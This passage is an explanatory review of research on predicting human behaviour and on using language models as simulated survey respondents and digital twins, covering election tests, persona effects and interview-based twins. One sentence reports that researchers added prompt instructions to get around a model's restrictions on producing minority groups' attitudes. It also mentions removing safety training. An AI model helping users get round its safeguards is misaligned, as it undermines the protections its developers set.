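Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, did both. The 147 researchers who took part in 2024 used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used official registers, with about 4 million people to learn from. Others used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, and could learn from 987 of them. Sivak and colleagues scored the predictions by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of actual parents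 that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

The best model reached an F1 of 0.59 with the registers and 0.76 with the survey. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the register model also had larger errors when both models predicted outcomes for the same people. The survey's main advantage was asking people whether and when they intended to have children. That question alone gave an F1 of 0.64. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, each scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below the winning combination of decision trees.

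To estimate a ceiling, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions, and chance in conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. A model given each person's age, partnership and intentions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the simulated survey, depending on how many births resulted from contraceptive failure. So these kinds of chance explain only part of the gap between 0.76 and 1. The true ceiling could be higher, because some of what the simulation treats as chance may depend on genes or environment, which someone could measure. It could also be lower, because the simulation leaves out chance in people's jobs and relationships.

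Next month's answers about a driving charge should be easier to predict than births over three years or grades after six years, because less can happen in a month. Yan and Rahal similarly argue that votes in the next election are easier to predict than votes two elections later.

### Running the same history again

Repeating a process from the same starting conditions shows how much those conditions determine the outcome. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw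 how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads.

A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds where listeners saw download counts than between two random halves of the group that saw none. The difference grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity. If a song's quality is measured by its success in the group without counts, the best songs rarely did badly in the worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The worlds had the same songs and equivalent groups of listeners, so the extra variation came from people reacting to earlier choices, some of which were accidental.

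Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this kind of unpredictability. Taken literally, that is too strong, because someone who knew the order in which listeners would arrive, and how each would react to every possible count, could in principle work out the winner. In practice, no record company has this information before a release. The same would be true of a city where residents can see how many neighbours have signed a petition against the charge.

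Nobody can rerun Twitter, so Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, combined real data with a simulation. They first tried to predict how often users would share a link, using only information available before the first tweet. Their data covered 852 million tweets and included each link's content and topic, details about the users, and the success of earlier tweets. Models using content features had an R² well below 0.05, even when they included the link's past success. The best model reached 0.48, and a model using only the user's past success did almost as well.

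They then built an artificial network of 7 million users in which each person who shares a link passes it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. They simulated 1,000 cascades for every combination of starting user and infectiousness, which is the expected number of new people each sharer reaches. The 1,000 runs for each combination start from identical conditions, so the variance among them is the error that even a forecaster who knows the starting user and the infectiousness exactly cannot eliminate.

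If all links are equally infectious, at a level that matches real Twitter, this forecaster reaches an R² of 0.93. It does this well because it knows which users start each cascade, and some have far more followers than others. If infectiousness varies by just 15% between links, the highest possible R² falls to 0.60. The forecaster still knows how infectious each link is, but the more infectious links produce large cascades whose sizes vary widely. Imperfect knowledge lowers R² further. In another run with equally infectious links, increasing the error in the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness from 20% to 30% reduced R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

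These ceilings depend on a very simple model of how people share things, and on R², which is sensitive to a few huge cascades. They also apply only to forecasts made before a cascade starts. Forecasts improve a great deal after that, because early success tends to continue. For example, a city that cannot predict in advance whether a protest will spread can make a better forecast after watching the first few days.

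### Why averages can be easier

A forecaster who cannot predict individual outcomes may still predict their average well. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study whose model explained only 34% of the variance in the size of individual cascades. Yet for each kind of cascade, the model's predictions matched the average actual size almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98.

Combining several measurements of one person can help in the same way, because chance influences on single answers partly cancel out. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² that was low throughout, but higher for scales, which combine several questions (0.06), than for other outcomes (0.02).

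A city's average answer can be predicted much more accurately than one resident's. Suppose officials know the average answer to expect but nothing about individual residents, whose answers have a variance of 5.2. Their typical error for one resident is 2.28 points. If the residents' deviations are independent, the variance of the average over n residents is 5.2/n, so the typical error for the average of 10,000 residents is 0.02 points. This assumes that the officials expect the right average. If they expect 5 and the true figure is 4, including more residents won't remove the one-point error.

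The deviations also have to be independent, and a scandal at the transport department could turn the whole city against the charge in one morning. If any two residents' deviations have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

5.2 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a ρ of only 0.05, the typical error for 10,000 residents is 0.51 points, and adding another million residents hardly changes it. Social influence has a similar effect. A song's share of downloads in Music Lab combined many people's choices, but it was hard to predict because those people had reacted to one another. The song's average share over several worlds would be easier to predict, but the city has only one history.

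The charge's effect can be easier to predict than the level of support or traffic. If the city charges a random half of its drivers, a week of heavy rain will affect both halves. As long as the rain changes driving by the same amount in each half, its effect cancels out when the officials subtract one average from the other.

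## Simulated survey samples: averages, spread and subgroups

The members of a simulated sample all come from one language model, so their errors may not cancel out as independent errors do. Most of the evidence comes from American politics, where researchers can compare simulated answers with large real surveys.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT as survey respondents

Argyle and colleagues ran the first large test with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They used personas of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a series of academic surveys about people's politics and how they voted. The model used these personas to predict how thousands of respondents had voted for president in 2012, 2016 and 2020, and its predictions matched about 90% of the real votes.

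The averages were close too. In 2012 the model gave the Republican candidate 39% of the vote, and the real respondents gave him 40%. The model's figure was 43% against the respondents' 48% in 2016, and 47% against 41% in 2020. The 2020 comparison is the most informative, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The model still predicted individual votes well, but its average was six points too high.

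These personas included each person's party and ideology. Most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate, so the rule that Democrats vote for the Democrat and Republicans for the Republican would also have predicted most votes correctly. A city has no comparable rule for predicting who will support a driving charge.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on ANES respondents and had it rate 11 social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied less from person to person.

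They also fitted the same regressions to both sets of answers. A regression coefficient shows how much a rating changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. For the driving charge, one coefficient might show how much support rises with each year of education among people of the same age and politics. In the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients differed from the real ones by more than chance would explain, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. A city that relied on the simulated data could conclude that support for the charge rises with education when it actually falls.

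Too little spread also makes a survey look more precise than it is, because statisticians calculate the margin of error from the spread. The five residents' simulated answers had a standard deviation 0.39 times the real one. With that spread, a simulated survey would appear as precise as a real survey of about 6.5 times as many people.

Bisbee and colleagues also reran the same prompt during a three-month period and got significantly different results. A city that repeated its simulation to see whether opinion had shifted could therefore mistake a change in the model for a change in residents' opinions.

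### Why the test must come before the answer

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. A newer model may do better on an old survey, but possibly only because its training text includes the results. Suppose the local newspaper reported last year that 43% of residents supported a driving charge. A model trained on that article could return 43% for any set of personas and would be wrong as soon as opinion changed. Peng and colleagues raise this problem with earlier tests of digital twins, which used well-known surveys.

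An out-of-sample test avoids the problem by using outcomes that cannot have been in the model's training data. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, ran one on the American midterm elections of November 2026 and reported the results in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026).

The researchers started from a table of 21 million types of voter, with an estimate of how many people belong to each. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and national survey figures for party identification in 2026. They then drew 1,000 personas from this table for each of 14 states with a competitive Senate race. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol supplied the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

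| | Simulated samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The margin is the gap between the two main candidates, and the root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error. It combines the lean that all states share with the errors that differ from state to state:

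(root-mean-square error)² = (average error)² + variance of the errors between states

For the simulated samples this gives 68.9 = 32.5 + 36.4, and for the polls 41.0 = 14.4 + 26.5. About two-thirds of the difference comes from the simulation's larger lean towards Republicans. Without any lean, the typical errors would have been 6.0 points for the simulated samples and 5.1 for the polls, but forecasters discover the lean only after the election.

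The test doesn't establish a large difference in accuracy. All 14 races took place on the same day and in the same national mood, so they provide less evidence than 14 independent races would. The difference of one correct winner could easily be luck, and the researchers used preliminary returns. Verasight also has a commercial interest in the outcome, although it documents its simulation method publicly.

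An error two points larger than that of the polls is respectable for a method that asked nobody about the Senate candidates, but some of the accuracy comes from the table of voters. A forecaster could shift each state's 2024 margin by the national change in party identification, without using a language model. That forecast would be a good simple baseline for judging how much the model adds.

Verasight describes elections as arguably the best case for simulated samples. Journalists write about elections constantly, and a person's last vote strongly predicts their next one. Few local policies have either advantage.

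### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight's first test included a question closer to the city's. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) used a survey of 1,500 American adults and several OpenAI models. The questions covered approval of President Trump, which party people would support in congressional elections, and a new proposal on zoning for housing. The best model's estimate of Trump's approval was about four points off. A later Verasight report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026), describes this as slightly more than the difference expected from running another survey. The simulation quickly became unreliable beyond the overall figures for approval and party vote.

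The model estimated Trump's overall approval well, but it misclassified about 20% of the people who disapproved of him. If 55% of a sample disapprove and the rest approve, that error alone shifts the result by 11 points. The total would be only four points off if the model also misclassified approvers who make up about 7% of the sample. This cancellation would help a city that wanted only the total, but a city that used the simulation to decide whom to consult would contact many of the wrong people.

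The later tests show a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions. In the 2026 report, the simulation was off by about 2 points on questions pollsters ask all the time and by up to 12.8 points on newer ones. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* records an error of 11.3 points on an immigration question. In that report's tests, using GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and adding more personal data did not reliably improve accuracy.

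Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, tested a wider range of subjects. They invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, and put the questions to 2,000 American adults. For each person, they wrote a persona with age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, place, ideology, party and 2024 vote, and had GPT-5.2 answer the same questions. They compared the share of people in each sample who chose each of 305 options, from 52 questions that allowed only one answer.

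On average, the simulated share was 14.5 percentage points off. A second random sample of 2,000 people would usually differ from the first by only a point or two. The error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. These averages hide large differences between questions:

| Question about | Average error per option |
|---|---|
| Restricting Black Lives Matter protests | 2.5 points |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 points |
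| Interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 points |
| Customer service trends | 27 points |
| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 points |
| Whether employers respect online degrees | 33 points |

The theme park is imaginary, so the training text is unlikely to contain earlier polls about it. The model could still do well because attitudes to Trump follow party lines closely.

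An overall error of 14.5 points is large, because the shares for each question add up to 100% and the average share across the 305 options is only about 17%. Guessing 0% for every option would give an average error of about 17 points. Guessing equal shares is more sensible. If the real shares for five options are 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8%, guessing 20% for each is off by 8 points on average. On a question like this, a simulation with an error of 14.5 points would be less accurate than guessing equal shares.

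In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the Pew Research Center, a non-profit that surveys the American public, compared digital twins' simulated answers with its own high-quality polls. It concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Pew doesn't sell surveys, so its negative conclusion adds weight to Verasight's. But Pew isn't impartial about polling, since it believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public.

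A simulated sample would probably predict opinion on the driving charge best if that opinion divided along party lines and the national press had covered similar schemes for years. It would be less reliable if opinion depended on things like whether a resident's bus arrives on time.

### Why simulated respondents are too alike

Morris and Leff attribute the pattern to how well demographic facts predict an answer. They argue that a model has no good basis for predicting which people in a group have had poor medical care. This explains errors about individuals but does not fully explain errors in the average. If 30% of every group has had poor care, a simulation can get the average right by having a random 30% of its respondents report poor care.

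The total can be wrong if each simulated respondent instead gives the most likely answer for its persona. If 30% of each group has had poor care, the most likely answer is always "no", so the simulated total is 0% rather than 30%. But if 95% of one party's supporters agree with a statement and 95% of the other's disagree, using each person's most likely answer gives nearly the right total. This would explain much of the contrast between the medical and political questions.

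The same explanation fits the results of Morris and Leff's questions that allowed several answers. One asked which animals people thought they could defeat unarmed, from a list that included a rat, a gorilla and a velociraptor. Across these questions, the simulated respondents never selected 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of real people had chosen. If a model selects only options that are more likely than not, it will never select an option that 40% of every group chooses. Morris and Leff considered these results so poor that they left the questions out of their main analysis.

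Even a model that predicts the right average for every persona can lose most of the spread. Suppose people who share a persona still differ widely, so that only 0.8 of the residents' variance of 5.2 lies between the persona averages. If the model always answers with the persona's average, it loses the other 4.4. The ratio of simulated to real standard deviation is then √(0.8 / 5.2), or 0.39, the same as in the table of five residents.

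Sampling a chat model repeatedly may not restore the missing variance, because chat models often repeat the same answer. A language model first learns a range of possible continuations from text written by many people. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to produce replies that raters prefer. This second stage, known as instruction tuning, can concentrate the probability on a single reply, which helps the model answer factual questions but makes it worse at imitating a population.

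The paper *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* distinguishes between stating what percentage of people would give each answer and producing those percentages by answering many times as one of those people. A model may be able to do the first but not the second.

Suppose the probabilities given earlier for the 34-year-old woman are correct, so that 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 15% and 5% of real women like her would give the answers 1 to 7. Their answers average 4.25, with a standard deviation of 1.51. A model that always returns the most common answer gives 5 every time, so its average is 0.75 points too high and its answers have no spread. The same model might list the seven percentages correctly if asked.

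A simple remedy is to ask the model for the percentages and draw the answers with an ordinary random-number generator. The generator picks a number between 0 and 100. A number up to 5 gives the answer 1, a number from 5 to 15 gives the answer 2, and so on. A draw of 62 falls between 50 and 80, so the simulated woman answers 5. Over many draws, the answers have the average and spread implied by the model's percentages.

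The simulated sample is only as accurate as the percentages the model states. Drawing the answer to each question separately also loses the connection between answers. The program might make a respondent a daily driver and then a strong supporter of the charge, even if hardly any daily drivers support it. To avoid this, the researcher can add each drawn answer to the persona before asking for the next set of percentages. Morris and Leff, who submitted every question separately, expect better results from interviewing each simulated respondent in a single session, where earlier answers can inform later ones.

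Restoring the spread also makes predictions for individuals worse. If the city predicts 4.25 for every woman who fits the description, the typical error is 1.51 points. If it draws each answer at random from the correct percentages, the typical error rises to 2.14, because the chance variation in the draw adds to the variation among the women. A method that predicts individuals more accurately may reproduce the spread less well. The city should use the average to predict one woman's answer, and the random draws to estimate how many women will strongly oppose the charge.

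### Are differences between groups too large or too small?

According to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the Pew report, simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Verasight's election test compared simulated votes with group estimates from a CNN poll of real voters. The simulation usually got the direction of the group differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but it made them too small rather than too large.

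These results are compatible if the two simulations turned a model's output into answers differently. For example, a model might correctly assign left-wing residents a 65% probability of supporting the charge and right-wing residents a 35% probability. If each simulated resident then gives the more likely answer, support will be 100% on the left and 0% on the right, and the gap will grow from 30 points to 100. If the two groups are the same size, overall support will still be correct, at 50%. This procedure would produce nearly universal answers like Pew's.

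Verasight's election test used probabilities, which avoids the rounding. Averaging the probabilities in the example would preserve the 30-point gap. If the model assigned probabilities closer to 50%, such as 58% and 42%, the gap would shrink to 16 points.

The voter table could shrink the gaps as well. Suppose 60% of young voters and 40% of old ones belong to the left-wing party, and 95% of each party's members vote for their own side. The left-wing candidate then gets 59% of the young vote and 41% of the old vote, a gap of 18 points. Now suppose that 15% of young members of the right-wing party switch sides instead of 5%. The true gap is then 22 points. A model that predicts from party and ignores age will still get the direction right, because the table contains the correct number of young members of the left-wing party, but it will miss the other four points. This explanation fits the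 groups on which the simulation did worst, namely young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. For the last two groups, party or past vote is a poor predictor.

A simulation also has less room to exaggerate agreement among a party's members in elections than on opinion questions. When 95% of them vote for the party's candidate, a simulation can overstate that share by at most 5 percentage points, compared with 35 points for a driving charge that 65% of them support.

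Verasight's own tests found opposite kinds of error. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the company's 2025 simulation exaggerated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points. In the June 2026 test, the simulation pulled the answers of party groups towards an even split. The difference between the two procedures is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the conflict with Pew. Researchers could test it by running the same model, personas and questions twice, recording single answers the first time and probabilities the second.

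Morris and Leff's survey may seem to provide further evidence of compression. When they plotted the simulated share for each option against the real share, the slope was 0.82, and they concluded that the model avoids extreme results. But a slope depends on two things:

slope = correlation × (spread of the simulated shares / spread of the real shares)

If the correlation were 0.7, for example, a slope of 0.82 would mean that the simulated shares were 17% more spread out than the real ones. The slope shows that simulated shares tend to be too low for common answers and too high for rare ones, but not whether they are less extreme overall. The options that no simulated respondent selected suggest that some simulated shares are more extreme than the real ones.

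If the simulation exaggerates differences between groups, the city council could expect a bitter conflict between drivers and cyclists who in fact mostly agree. The council could also overlook a district where nearly everyone objects if the simulation makes those differences too small.

### Small groups and the order of the facts

Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that simulated samples were substantially less accurate for less common combinations of characteristics, such as Black Republicans. This contradicts some researchers' hope that such samples would help with people whom pollsters struggle to reach. In Verasight's first test, errors averaged about 15 points for Black and Hispanic respondents and reached 30 for the smallest groups.

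A real survey of 1,500 people may also be far off for a group with only 20 members in the sample. But that error comes mostly from chance, and the pollster can reduce it by interviewing more of the group. If the training text contains little about how Black Republicans see an issue, simulating another thousand of them adds no information. In the June 2026 Verasight test, adding simulated respondents likewise barely improved accuracy.

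A developer's safety measures can also affect how a model answers for minority groups. Morris and Leff had to add instructions to their prompt to get around restrictions on generating the attitudes of such groups. A model might also comply but give an unusually cautious answer, which would be harder to notice than a refusal.

Kennedy and colleagues still consider language models impressive compared with other ways to generate artificial survey data, given how easy they are to use. Their most worrying result is that changing only the order of the facts about each respondent in the prompt, while keeping the facts and the question the same, could move the overall result by ten percentage points or more. If a city simulated 10,000 residents, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about one point, but listing politics before age in the personas might change the result by ten points.

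## How much must be known about one person

Most of the personas in these simulated samples contained about ten facts. A council could learn much more about a resident from several hundred survey answers or a long interview, and could use these to build a digital twin. Each extra source of detail takes more of the resident's time, so it matters how much it improves accuracy.

### A two-hour interview

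Park and colleagues compared several layers on the same people. In 2024 an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each, asking about their lives and their views on current issues. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

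The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 different parts of this material and had it predict each person's answers to 150 GSS questions. They withheld the answer to the question being predicted and dropped 27 questions that nearly repeated one from the interview. The last column below shows where each result falls between the two yardsticks from the first section. The trivial guess here is the sample's most common answer.

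| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Position between the yardsticks |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predictions based on demographic facts were about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. As a share of test–retest agreement, the accuracy of the demographic predictions would be 76%.

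The interview could have been much shorter. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the model still matched 67.1% of answers, so the remaining 20%, about 24 minutes of talk, provided three-quarters of the interview's gain over demographics. Given a bullet-point summary instead of the transcript, the model matched 68.7%, which suggests that the gain came mostly from what people said rather than how they said it.

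In the transcripts, people directly stated the answer to about one question in ten, often while talking about something else. For another four in ten, the model had a basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The two-hour conversations offered no clear evidence on the remaining half or so.

Personal detail didn't help with the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two rounds. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews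 reveal people's values but not how they act on them when money is at stake. An interview with Colin might therefore improve a forecast of his opinion of the charge but not of how often he would pay it.

After collecting the data, three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They report the failure on the games as plainly as the success on the survey.

### Five hundred answers and new questions

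Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins, contains 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and shopping. In the first test, twins built from it predicted answers the model had not seen with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which participants gave the same answers when asked again. But the test used well-known experiments, so it was not a true out-of-sample test.

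Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, therefore ran 19 further studies on members of the same panel and their twins. The studies, many of them new or unpublished, covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and news sharing. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes and gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of each person's earlier answers.

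The twins reached an average accuracy of 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, and test–retest agreement, measured on different tasks, was 0.817. By these figures, the twins closed 63% of the gap between random guessing and test–retest agreement. *Synthetic Personalities* lists two more results from the mega-study. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model told nothing about the person scored 0.734. If the 0.734 score is the baseline instead of random guessing, the full twins closed 17% of the gap.

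The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged about 0.2. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins partly captured who would answer higher than whom. Giving the model a person's full history instead of demographics raised the correlation but barely changed accuracy. The twins' answers varied too little on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

On one question, about feeling a lack of control, the full history raised correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The five residents can illustrate how correlation can rise while accuracy barely changes. Their demographic personas had an accuracy of 0.67 and a correlation of 0. Suppose digital twins of the same people answer 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, where the real answers were 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The twins miss by 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0 points, so their accuracy is also 0.67, but their correlation is 0.83.

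The twins correctly rank Nadia lowest and Joan highest, but their answers are two points too high on average and far too close together. The city could use the answers to decide whom to consult first, but not to estimate how many residents oppose the charge.

A correlation of 0.2 could not improve accuracy much even if the predictions had the right level and spread. The best straight-line correction multiplies the typical error (the root mean squared error) by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. This reduces the error by 2% when r = 0.2 and by 19% when r = 0.59.

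### Two kinds of correlation

The mega-study's correlation of 0.2 does not necessarily contradict the 0.86 that Park and colleagues report for personality traits because, as Peng and colleagues point out, the two teams calculate different things. Park and colleagues compare a person with their twin across many questions, while the mega-study compares many people with their twins on one question.

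The first kind can be high even when a simulation does not distinguish between people, as with clean air and parking fines. The personality results show this effect. With demographics alone, the correlation was already 0.73, but the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as when everyone was assigned the sample's average traits. Using the interview and survey answers together reduced the error to 0.47, which is better evidence that the twins captured something about individuals.

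### How the benefit grows with the number of answers

*Synthetic Personalities* measured the benefit of adding information about a person, using 500 members of a long-running German household panel. Each twin started with 38 demographic facts. The researchers then added the person's answers to other questions in blocks of 182, and tested every version on the same 183 questions. The figures below are for the version with the highest correlation, which used the open model Qwen 3.

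| Answers added to the demographic facts | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.717 | 0.299 |
| 182 | 0.707 | 0.359 |
| 364 | 0.735 | 0.468 |
| 546 | 0.753 | 0.565 |
| 728 | 0.767 | 0.590 |

Across all the models and prompts in the study, accuracy rose on average by about 5 percentage points and correlation by 0.22. The first block added nothing to accuracy, and the last added less than 0.01 to correlation.

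These correlations are across people, as in the mega-study, and they are far higher than 0.2, probably because the researchers drew the test questions at random from the same questionnaire as the twins' material. Someone's answers about their job or home often help predict their answer to another question on those subjects. The mega-study asked about subjects that the earlier survey had not covered. A city that has never asked residents about travel should expect results closer to the mega-study's.

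Forecasts of later answers are also harder to improve. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch panel members' answers from before 2023 to predict their answers from 2023 onwards. In one of its two tests, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers with no personal information, 51% with 34 background facts, and 53% with a summary of the person's history plus the most relevant past answers. The predictions were worst for people with rare patterns of answers, which is a problem for a council that wants to find residents with unusual objections.

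### When the persona decides too much

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) examined what models do with the facts they receive about a person, using 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about one respondent: their country, nine facts about their circumstances, and how much they cared about 21 values, such as tradition or protecting nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as that person.

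For each question, the researchers used regressions to predict the answers from the 31 facts, separately for the real people and for each model. They then expressed the predictable variation as a share of the variance in the human answers:

share = R² × (variance of the answers / variance of the human answers)

The average share was 0.19 for the real people, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the persona determines the simulated answer much more than it does the real person's. For example, residents who care a lot about nature might rate the charge anywhere from 2 to 7, while their simulated counterparts nearly all rate it 6.

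Although the simulated answers depended strongly on the persona, they correlated only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with the matched people's answers. A regression using the same 31 facts, fitted to other respondents' real answers, reached 0.44. The models therefore gave the facts the wrong weights, relying heavily on whichever value sounded most like the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25% in people's. The best predictor of people's answers was their country, which has no obvious connection with the question's wording.

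When the researchers withheld the three most influential facts for each question from GPT-5-mini, the share of variation due to the persona fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.23. The other 28 facts had accounted for 0.18 when the model was given the whole persona, so their influence grew once the top three were gone. In an earlier run that withheld only the most influential fact, the second most influential fact took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

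The answers also became more uniform. The most common option's share rose from 45% to 55%, although a person who knew less about someone would have reason to be less certain. Suchecki and Florès conclude that the model does not represent its own ignorance. But their prompt let the model choose only one option, with no explanation, so it could not express doubt. Asking for probabilities would test that claim more fairly.

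Running the same prompt repeatedly does not reproduce the differences between people that the persona leaves unexplained. For GPT-5-mini, variation between runs was only 12% of that unexplained human variation.

Suchecki and Florès warn that adding detail to a persona may make the answers more predictable without making them more individual. Park and colleagues found a more encouraging result with much richer material, the person's interview and survey answers. Simulations based on this material matched the actual person on 73% of answers and a generic simulation, of no particular person, on 64%. Simulations based on demographics matched the person on 61% of answers and the generic simulation on 75%.

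### Predicting opinions from other opinions

In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three open language models with an ordinary statistical method that had the same information about each person. They used a telephone survey held in Taiwan after the 2024 elections. Each model received five demographic facts about a person, that person's answers to 28 questions and the overall distribution of answers, then predicted the person's answers to 14 more questions. The researchers call this cross-survey transfer, although all the questions come from one survey.

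| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Best language model | 52.1% |
| Random forest on demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

A random forest combines many decision trees, and this one learned from about 960 other respondents' answers to the questions it had to predict. The language models saw no such examples. Ku and colleagues stress that the best language model reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy. Its improvement over always predicting the most common answer was about half as large as the random forest's.

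The gap depended on the subject. On which party would do most for welfare, the language models averaged 67% and the random forest 66%. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, the language models averaged 23% and the random forest 56%. The 28 answers included the person's national identity and views on the pace of both independence and unification, so the models had relevant evidence. Ku and colleagues suggest that the long scale and the models' caution on sensitive subjects both contributed. Removing the safety training improved one model's result on this question and worsened another's.

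If a person's view of a driving charge follows party loyalty, a language model may need no local examples to predict it. If the view depends on several local considerations at once, the model may have all the relevant answers and still combine them badly.

### Choosing and organising the facts

If models use long histories badly, a shorter, better-chosen history might work as well or better. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested this on questions from Twin-2K-500 about whether a person would buy a product at a given price. A program had a language model propose traits that might matter and find the relevant answers in each person's history. The program kept a trait only if adding it improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products.

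Two traits remained, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, which together used only seven survey answers. The program also learned a rule for when each trait should count. The researchers then tested the result on 30 other people and 20 other products. These people had answered the purchase questions twice, so there were two sets of answers to predict. Replacing the full history with the seven answers and the rule raised accuracy from 57% to 62% on the first set and from 56% to 63% on the second. The people gave the same answer both times in 85% of cases. Larger models that read the full history were not clearly more accurate than the small model with seven answers.

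The improvement isn't due to selection alone, because the program also learned from 400 real purchase decisions that the full-history version never used. The improvement also covers only one kind of question. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026), a second study by the same team, sorted each history under fixed headings for the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value, without learning from purchase decisions. Accuracy rose by only about 1.2 percentage points over the raw history. Most of the gain came from the part on what people value, and the gain was concentrated in the same purchase questions.

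The German results appear to show the opposite, since the twins there kept improving up to about 550 answers. The researchers had ranked questions by how evenly people's answers were distributed, reasoning that a question everyone answers alike reveals little about anyone, but random blocks of questions worked just as well. A question can divide people sharply and still be irrelevant to the question being predicted. When nobody selects questions for relevance, adding hundreds of answers may help mainly by making it more likely that a few are relevant.

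For the driving charge, the city could start by asking when a resident travels, whether a bus runs at that time, and what they would have to give up to pay. These questions take a few minutes. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and they recommend this kind of material for simulations that will serve many purposes. If the council wants only Nadia's opinion of the charge, asking her would be much cheaper.

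### Is the rest of the person noise?

Even the best digital twins miss much of what distinguishes one person from another. This may be because people answer partly at random, in which case no amount of information would help, or because people have stable differences that the models fail to capture.

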